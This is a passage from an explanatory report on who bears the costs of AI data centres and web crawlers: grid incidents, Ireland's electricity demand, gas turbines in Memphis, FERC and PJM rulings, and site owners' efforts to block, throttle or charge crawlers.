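Regulators have accepted that the mechanism is real, but they have few binding rules to address it. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, asks grid companies to take seven steps, including testing how new data centres respond to voltage changes. The companies must report what they have done but face no penalty for doing nothing. It was the third alert of this severity in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert covers AI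 training, crypto mining and ordinary data centres.

Six days before the July 2026 event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM expects the rules on which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate to follow in 2027. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) describes Texas's own proposed rule, which would forbid new sites to disconnect from the grid merely because they had counted a certain number of dips.

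### Ireland: almost a quarter of the country's electricity

Ireland's problem is steady growth in demand, which its statisticians have measured for a decade. The Central Statistics Office, or CSO, publishes the figures:

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 24,551 | 18% |
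| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Households used 28% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, only slightly more than data centres. Data centres account for 77% of the growth in the country's electricity use since 2015. Electricity meters don't record what kind of business a customer runs, so the Central Statistics Office identifies data centres by searching for known operators' names, reading industry reports and checking large customers one by one. This method could miss small sites, but probably not enough of them to change the figures much.

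Data centres use a much larger share of the electricity around Dublin than in Ireland as a whole. They account for roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, a commentary by the law firm Philip Lee. Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, feared that the region would run short of both power plants and lines. In November 2021 it told the grid companies to offer data centres connections only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system.

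The CRU said that a moratorium was not appropriate, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by another law firm, William Fry, argues that the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. Both firms advise businesses on the rules, and data-centre developers had an interest in relaxing them. Despite the criteria, data centres' electricity consumption rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, probably because sites that already had connections kept using more of their capacity.

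The CRU replaced this approach in December 2025. Its *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres* requires a data centre to provide power plants or batteries on or near its site and make them available to the electricity market. At sites with connections above about 10 megawatts, new renewable sources must also supply at least 80% of annual demand, according to DLA Piper (2026). The grid companies must still consider whether a site is in a region short of capacity. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the decision names greater Dublin as an area under "significant pressures" and gives data centres six years to meet the requirements.

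The growth in demand is well established, but the harm to other customers is less so, because the regulator acted on a forecast of shortage. Language models account for little of the early growth. About 63% of the increase between 2015 and 2025 came by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared. They may account for more in future. A parliamentary committee heard in September that data centres could use about 35% of Ireland's electricity by 2035, and that new sites designed for AI can each need more power than 100,000 homes, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

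### Gas turbines in Memphis

When the grid can't supply a data centre soon enough, the owner may generate power on site, which reduces demand on the grid but brings exhaust closer to neighbours. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre in a former factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, to train the models behind Grok. The site needed more electricity than the local utility could deliver at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines.

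The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, documented the turbines from the air in spring 2025. It counted 35, with about 420 megawatts of combined capacity, and published thermal images that suggested most were running. The site had no air-pollution permit for them. The county health department had treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

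Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods already had pollution from several industrial sources. Air tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured. The law center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main harmful gas in smog.

The photographs and the permit show that the turbines were there and emitted pollution, but not how much of the pollution residents breathed came from xAI or whether xAI's pollution made anyone ill. Finding that out would take long-term measurements from before and after the turbines arrived, and a way to separate their emissions from those of the area's other sources. The link to language models is much stronger than in Virginia or Ireland, because xAI built the site to train them.

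Most data centres run their own generators only for tests and emergencies, but many can start at once, as the incidents in Virginia show. If diesel engines supplied the 1,260 megawatts of demand that left the grid in July 2024, and ran for three hours (an illustrative duration), they produced about 3,800 megawatt-hours, as much as 126,000 households use in a day. Noise is a more regular complaint. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found in 2024 that data centre noise rarely broke local limits, but that the constant sound troubled some nearby residents.

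### What Loudoun County gained

Loudoun County, at the centre of the Virginia incidents, has also gained the most from the industry. Its data centres can draw up to about 4,250 megawatts, according to Dominion. Their owners pay local tax on the buildings and on the expensive computers inside, which they replace every few years. The data centres also use few county services, since they add no pupils to local schools.

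JLARC found that data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with an established data centre industry, and Loudoun had the highest share. If data centres pay 31% of a county's revenue, everyone else would have to pay 45% more to replace that money. This calculation somewhat overstates the gain, because other businesses would have used some of the land and paid tax too.

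Local tax revenue is easier to trace to data centres than electricity prices are, because the tax office knows who paid. But the money stays in the county, so households elsewhere in PJM that pay higher capacity prices receive none of it. The county also depends heavily on one industry, whose equipment quickly loses its taxable value if owners stop replacing it.

### What residents believe and how they vote

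In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre near their home. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026, most of them proposing limits on construction. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

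Polls and votes measure belief and opposition, not cost. An electricity bill doesn't show how much of an increase came from data centres, so people who blame them are relying on news reports, on neighbours or on the increase coming in the same year as a new data centre. The market monitor's estimates support PJM customers who blame data centres for part of the 2025 increase, but Californians who blame them for recent increases there would mostly be wrong.

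Residents can also have good reasons to oppose a data centre that have nothing to do with bills, such as noise, the loss of farmland or a company's secret negotiations. A yes-or-no vote does not distinguish between these reasons. The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project is already in dispute. The 41 results are therefore weak evidence about the many towns where data centres operate without a campaign against them.

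## What happened when heavy users were blocked, limited or charged

Downloads at Read the Docs fell by three quarters after it blocked the bots that Cloudflare classes as AI crawlers. This drop is better evidence of who caused the traffic than the names in a server log. Site owners, utilities and regulators have tried many other ways to turn heavy users away or charge them. Most of these attempts are recent, but they already show where an owner can shift a cost back to the company that caused it.

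### Blocking and slowing crawlers

A site can refuse requests from any crawler that identifies itself. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid for the pages. The default matters because many site owners never change their settings.

Blocked crawlers can keep sending requests, but Cloudflare turns them away with a short reply, and the site owner's server does no work. Cloudflare's customers also don't pay for the data in blocked requests, according to *Вместо посетителей — счёт за серверы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the company's November earnings call. Request counts therefore can't show whether the new default helped. Training crawlers' share of AI crawler requests on Cloudflare's network more than doubled between spring 2025 and June 2026, so the default apparently didn't discourage them, but sites that blocked them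 may still have avoided nearly all of the cost.

Blocking by name also gives crawlers a reason to hide their names, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing a month after the announcement.

A rate limit slows down any address that sends too many requests, so a site doesn't need to know the crawler's name. But in PatronView's worst surge, each address sent an average of only about ten requests a day. A limit of 100 requests a day per address would have stopped few of those addresses. It could also block students at a university where 300 of them share one address and each opens a single page.

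EFF recommends that site owners first add a cache and convert pages built from a database into static files, which a server can send with little work. This suits a newspaper with a few thousand articles but not a code host like SourceHut, where a single project can have 10 million pages of file history. Such a site can close those pages to everyone, as Fedora did, or test each visitor before building the page.

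### Puzzles for browsers

A proof-of-work page makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the site sends the article. The site gives the browser a random piece of text. The browser adds a number to it, scrambles the result with a standard formula and checks whether the output starts with enough zeros. If not, it tries another number. When the output must start with 16 binary zeros, a browser needs 65,536 attempts on average, while the site can check the answer with one. The site then gives the browser a pass, so the user doesn't have to wait at every page.

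The puzzles are meant to make mass crawling expensive, but they add very little to its cost. Suppose a puzzle takes one second and an hour of processor time costs the crawler's operator 5 cents. If each of the roughly 360,000 addresses in PatronView's surge had solved one puzzle, the operator would have paid for about 100 hours, or $5. Solving a separate puzzle for each of the 3.6 million requests would have cost $50. A reader with an old phone might need ten seconds for the same puzzle, so making it harder would drive readers away before it made crawling expensive.

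These pages probably work because many crawlers can't run the puzzle, which is a JavaScript program. Wikimedia's engineers found that only a fraction of the visitors behind their most resource-intensive requests ran JavaScript. This may also be why SourceHut got relief from a program that tests visitors' browsers. Crawler operators can pass such a test by controlling a real browser, though this takes more memory and processor time per page. The relief may fade as more operators do this.

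A CAPTCHA requires visitors to complete a task meant to be hard for programs, such as picking out photographs of buses. AI models can now do many of these tasks, while readers with poor eyesight still struggle with them. Other sites use fingerprinting, which records details of a visitor's device to recognise it. EFF warns that all these methods reduce privacy and ease of use, and advises site owners to think carefully before using them.

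### The Internet Archive and the case for an open web

Some defences shut out visitors who did little to cause the problem. More than 340 local news sites now restrict the crawlers that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, uses to save public copies of web pages. Publishers worry that AI companies could take articles from those copies instead of from the newspapers' own sites.

These restrictions do little to reduce the load on a newspaper's servers. If the Archive saved every page of a 10,000-page site once a month, it would send about 330 requests a day. Amazon's AI search crawler alone was fetching 117,000 pages a day from PatronView. The restrictions protect the text, but they make it harder for people to find articles that the newspaper has since changed or deleted. If a local paper closes and its site goes offline, there may be no public copy left.

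EFF argues that scraping itself is not the problem, because search engines, archives and researchers all depend on it. It wants bot operators to follow robots.txt, identify themselves and give site owners a way to ask for fewer visits. Read the Docs' experience supports the call for identification, since it recovered its $5,000 only because the crawler had identified itself.

EFF also points out that many companies collect the same pages for the same purpose. It suggests that shared data providers could supply all of these companies, so each one would not need to scrape every website itself.

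Shared copies have had mixed success as a substitute for crawling. Crawlers scraped the Community Science Institute and Wikimedia even though both offer bulk downloads, but about half of the chatbots that Seiden and colleagues traced relied on another company's search engine. The difference may be convenience, since a search engine supplies fresh pages from the whole web in one format, while each site's bulk download has its own.

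### Charging crawlers for pages

Cloudflare also lets site owners charge crawlers for access. Under the scheme described in its *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), an owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers have to pay it. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, a crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets the reply "402 Payment Required", a web standard that was rarely used before. The crawler can then repeat its request, accepting the price, to receive the page. The payment company Stripe handles the money.

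A fraction of a cent can cover the cost of serving a page. Read the Docs paid about 7 cents per gigabyte for the data its runaway crawler downloaded, so one download of a 5.9-megabyte file cost it roughly 0.04 cents. If PatronView charged Amazon's crawler a tenth of a cent per page, it would earn $117 a day at the current rate of crawling. If Amazon refused to pay, PatronView's server would handle about two thirds fewer page requests. PatronView would gain either way, provided the crawler didn't come back under another name.

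Publishers, however, mostly want to be paid for their articles, not their bandwidth. In September 2026 Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Use, which bases payment on how an AI company uses a page after collecting it. For example, a newspaper could earn money when a chatbot uses its article in an answer. Taking part is voluntary. Antipov explains that the AI company proposes terms, the publisher accepts or declines them, and Cloudflare keeps the accounts.

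Pay Per Use gives a company little reason to crawl less. Suppose a crawler fetches an article 100 times and a chatbot uses it once. Under Pay Per Crawl at a tenth of a cent per fetch, the company owes 10 cents. Under Pay Per Use, it owes one payment for the article and nothing for pages it collected but never used. Those unused pages are the most likely to miss the site's cache. Pay Per Use may therefore pay writers more fairly than Pay Per Crawl but protect servers less.

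Both schemes are still small. Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl as a private trial, and only a limited group is testing Pay Per Use. They show that a site can charge crawlers whose operators agree to pay, but it is too early to know how many will.

Sites also differ in whether they want payment. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave the hypothetical example of a person who asks an AI agent to choose a restaurant. The agent might read 1,000 restaurants' sites, and 999 of them would pay to serve it without gaining a customer. The restaurants might still welcome the agent for the chance of a booking. Online shops and travel sites often welcome agents too, but a news site that depends on advertising gains nothing from a visitor who never sees the adverts. On 4 November Cloudflare added controls that let owners admit personal agents, block particular ones or keep them away from pages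 with advertising.

### Paying to avoid repeat visits

OpenAI already pays Cloudflare to tell it when a page has changed, such as when a restaurant updates its prices, so that OpenAI's search crawler doesn't have to keep checking. If a menu changes once a month and a crawler checks it daily, these notices would cut about 30 requests a month to one.

PPC Land estimates that about half of crawls are wasted. If most of that waste is repeat visits to unchanged pages, notices could cut requests from the crawlers that use them by up to half. They wouldn't affect a crawler's first copy of a site, which puts the most pressure on the site's cache.

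This arrangement works because OpenAI saves computing and gets fresher pages, while the sites handle fewer requests. But the money goes to Cloudflare rather than to the site owners, and the service covers only sites whose changes Cloudflare can see. It also does not charge anyone for the damage that crawlers have already done.

The Wikimedia Foundation sells a similar service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's articles in a form that suits companies' software. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. It did not disclose what they pay, so outsiders cannot compare the income with what bots cost the Foundation.

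Three months after the deals, the Foundation was still reporting unprecedented growth in bot traffic, which may come from companies that have no deal. A paying company's crawlers could also continue if, as Petrillo and Müller found, its teams don't coordinate their scraping.

### Minimum payments from data centres

A utility knows who its largest customers are, and a data centre can't use the grid until the utility connects it. Many utilities set terms at that point through a large-load tariff. Besides a minimum payment, the tariff usually requires a long contract and collateral, which is money or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer doesn't pay.

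Suppose a data centre contracts for 500 megawatts at $10,000 per megawatt a month and must pay for at least 85% of that capacity, but uses only 200 megawatts. Its owner pays $51 million a year for 425 megawatts, instead of $24 million for the 200 it uses, and other customers don't have to cover the $27 million difference. If the owner fails with eight years left on the contract, it still owes $408 million in minimum payments. Collateral worth one year's payments would cover an eighth of that.

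The utility AEP Ohio has a tariff of this type, which the state's utilities commission approved in July 2025. A new data centre larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it has contracted for, even if it uses less. This requirement lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which the site builds up its demand. The owner must also prove it can pay, and owes a fee if it cancels the project.

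Developers' requests for power from AEP Ohio fell 57% after the tariff, from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. This suggests that many of the earlier requests were not firm plans. Developers can request power for the same project from several utilities, each of which counts it, and then build where they get power soonest. But some of the lost demand may have moved to utilities with easier terms, which would shift the burden elsewhere without reducing it.

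The tariff protects AEP Ohio's other customers mainly from paying for unused wires. Households there get their power through PJM's market, so a data centre that meets every condition of the tariff can still raise the capacity price they pay. The tariff sets the same terms for all data centres, whether they hold company databases or train language models.

### Power lines that cross state borders

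A state's tariff can't protect customers in other states from the cost of shared transmission lines. Regulators in Kansas made this point to FERC, which sets the rates for long-distance transmission. Kansas makes large customers pay a minimum towards transmission. But if a regional grid operator plans lines across several states for data centres that never open, all existing customers in the region still have to pay for the lines.

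FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued on 18 June, provisionally finds PJM's rules unjust because they don't require a cost recovery agreement for large customers. It proposes requiring one, under which whoever buys transmission for a data centre, usually a utility, would have to pay the owner of the lines a minimum amount even if the data centre used less power than planned or never opened.

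Suppose the lines in one area cost $270 million a year and serve 2,700 megawatts, so customers pay $100,000 per megawatt. The owner then spends another $60 million a year on lines for a 300-megawatt data centre. If the data centre never opens, the existing customers have to pay the whole $60 million. FERC's agreement is meant to prevent this.

If the data centre opens at full size, the total of $330 million is spread over 3,000 megawatts, so customers pay $110,000 per megawatt. Existing customers pay $27 million a year more than before, because the new lines cost more than the data centre pays. A minimum payment at the ordinary rate would not help them, because the data centre is already using all the power it asked for.

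Ratepayer advocates from five states raised a related objection on 17 July, telling FERC that the order fails to address who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. Part of FERC's answer is that its powers are limited. It sets wholesale transmission rates, while the states decide how to divide those costs among households and businesses.

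FERC wants PJM to publish which upgrades large customers need and what they cost, so that state regulators can charge the right customers. The chair of Iowa's utilities regulator had told FERC that without such information, "we can't assign the cost to the causer". This suggests regulators often can't identify even the direct cost of a line built for a data centre.

The order could also miss clusters of smaller data centres, because FERC suggests applying the rules to new customers of 50 megawatts or more. In the 2024 incident in Northern Virginia, data centres at about 60 connection points dropped an average of only 25 megawatts per point. FERC also doesn't intend to disrupt existing contracts.

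FERC also wants measures to discourage speculative requests, including a non-refundable application fee and a requirement that developers disclose similar requests elsewhere in PJM. Some utilities have acted without waiting for FERC. AES Ohio, which is separate from AEP Ohio, promised to count Amazon's payments for a data centre towards the cost of its lines, which reduces what its other customers owe. An association of utilities that depend on other companies' lines replied that such voluntary promises are not enough.

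*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM answered in November with a plan to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review. FERC had suggested that studies for large customers take no more than 60 to 90 days. The longer review would let planners match new demand with new supply, but a company in a hurry to open a data centre might prefer to generate its own power with gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

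### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026 President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which FERC describes as a commitment by data-centre developers to shield households from higher electricity prices. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the pledge is meant to ensure that large users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need.

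A company can keep a promise to pay for every power plant and line that a utility builds for it and still raise electricity prices for everyone while those plants are under construction. Shielding households from that increase would mean compensating them for the higher market price, which no ordinary electricity contract does.

A pledge doesn't change anyone's electricity bill by itself, because a utility collects what its contracts and approved rates allow. The promise binds a developer in practice only once it is written into one of them. FERC said it was encouraged by the pledge but still proposed mandatory agreements three months later. The Department of Energy, which supports the pledge, also urged PJM to change its market rules.

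### Cutting off data centres first

PJM's main problem is a shortage of power plants, and a large customer's payments don't help on a day when there isn't enough power. In November 2025 PJM's market monitor filed a complaint with FERC, arguing that PJM should make large customers wait in a queue until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the complaint, RTO Insider reports.

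PJM's board chose a softer rule. New data centres could connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). This would have let developers choose between paying for a new plant to get constant power and connecting sooner if they could pause work or use backup generators.

The Northern Virginia incidents show that data centres can disconnect from the grid quickly, but a planned interruption would last longer and need to start gradually. If the data centres ran diesel generators during it, their neighbours would breathe the exhaust.

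In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large customers because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared to discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The June order had considered a narrower power to disconnect large customers remotely in emergencies, with the customer paying for the equipment. That would protect the grid from damage, but it would not let PJM make data centres without their own supply the first to be cut off in every shortage.

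The decision weakens the consumer advocates' proposal for a separate auction, which depends on PJM being able to cut power to data centres that haven't bought enough capacity.

### An emergency auction and a shrinking forecast

In January 2026 the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. PJM's version, called the reliability backstop, is meant to fill the shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts left by the July auction for 2028/29. Its contracts would last up to 15 years, compared with one year in the ordinary auction.

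PJM would pay at most an average of $555 per megawatt per day, against the $325 it will pay under the July auction. At that maximum, the whole shortfall would cost:

6,800 megawatts × $555 × 365 days = $1.4 billion a year

Over 15 years that comes to about $21 billion. FERC accepted much of the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns over who would pay, Howland reported. PJM (2026) filed an amended version a month later, with bidding from 1 March 2027 and results on 10 May.

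Under the new version, each electricity supplier in PJM would pay according to the growth in large customers' demand between summer 2026 and 2028/29. Local utilities would have to report this growth, counting only firm projects. A supplier that leaves PJM would still owe its share.

The charge goes to the supplier, not to the data centre. Suppose PJM assigns 500 megawatts of growth to one supplier, which then owes $101 million a year at the maximum price. If the supplier charges only its new data centres, and they use 85% of those 500 megawatts on average, they pay an extra 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it spreads the bill over a million households instead, each pays $101 a year. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM has acknowledged its plan depends on states preventing suppliers from passing the bill to households.

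After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, 91% below the original target (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). At the maximum price, the yearly cost would fall from $1.4 billion to $128 million.

The lower forecasts could mean that much of the earlier demand was never real. This would fit with what happened in Ohio, where more than half of the requests disappeared once developers had to commit money. Households will still pay for the earlier demand because the July auction used the older forecast.

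But utilities also have a reason to report too little. Under the amended plan, one megawatt of reported growth could cost suppliers up to $3 million over 15 years. If utilities leave out projects that later go ahead, PJM will buy too little generating capacity, and the next shortage will raise prices for everyone. The small target could therefore reflect better information or the new incentive to hide demand, and it won't be clear which until the data centres open or fail to open.

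The table shows where PJM's main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who would bear the cost | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Queue until enough capacity is available | Developers, through delay | FERC denied the monitor's complaint |
| Cutting off data centres without their own supply first | New data centres | FERC rejected most of it in October |
| Minimum payments for transmission | Buyers of transmission for large customers | FERC proposed it in June, and PJM filed reforms in November |
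| Backstop auction | Suppliers with growing large customers | Bidding planned for March 2027 |

So far, none of these measures has reduced a household's bill. The price cap has reduced bills, but it limits what all buyers pay and doesn't change data centres' share of the cost.

### Paying for water works

Charging for water by volume brings in little money from a data centre that needs a lot of water on only a few days a year. The site in Wisconsin expects to use 23,000 gallons on an average day and 700,000 on the hottest. At an illustrative $5 per thousand gallons, it would pay about $42,000 a year. If extra treatment capacity costs $10 for each gallon per day, the utility would have to spend $7 million to serve the peak. Repaying that over 30 years at 5% interest would cost about $455,000 a year, about eleven times the data centre's bill.

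Other customers pay the difference unless the utility charges for reserved capacity or asks the company to pay for the works in advance. Google agreed to such a payment in The Dalles in 2021, when it agreed to spend $28.5 million on new water works that the city would own.

An agreement like this covers specific works, but a town's needs can grow afterwards. The Dalles now plans a larger reservoir, and the agreement's success is hard to judge because Google's part in that plan is unknown. A reservation charge would adjust more easily because it rises with the capacity a company requests. It would also discourage companies from reserving water they may never use, much as Ohio's minimum payments discouraged speculative requests for power.

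### Known customers and anonymous visitors

A data centre stays in one place for years, and its meter records all the electricity it uses. Its owner signs a contract before the power comes on, and the utility can hold collateral. A crawler, however, can visit a public page without permission, and its operator can change the crawler's name and IP address within minutes, so the site owner learns about the load only after serving it.

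Every data centre on the grid receives a bill, but on the web, charges and blocks apply to crawlers that give their real names. Disguised crawlers avoid both unless a site's owner recognises them by their behaviour. A company that identifies its crawler may therefore lose access to pages that a competitor with a disguised one still collects. As more sites charge, companies have a stronger incentive to disguise their crawlers.

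Content delivery networks (CDNs) could give websites some of the control that a meter gives a utility. Cloudflare, for example, can observe a crawler across many sites, block its requests before they reach a site's own server, and charge it for access. However, it can charge only the crawlers it recognises, and it protects only its own customers. Owners of small sites who run their own servers, such as Pratt Institute's Semantic Lab, would have to route their traffic through a large company to benefit.

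Data centres' costs to the grid are harder to assign when they spread through a shared price. A utility can measure what a data centre uses and usually knows which substation it built for the site, but when the capacity price rises, it can't put the increase on that data centre's bill alone. The division of powers between FERC and the states adds to the difficulty. That division was a main reason PJM's plan to interrupt data centres failed, even though PJM knew exactly which customers it wanted to interrupt.
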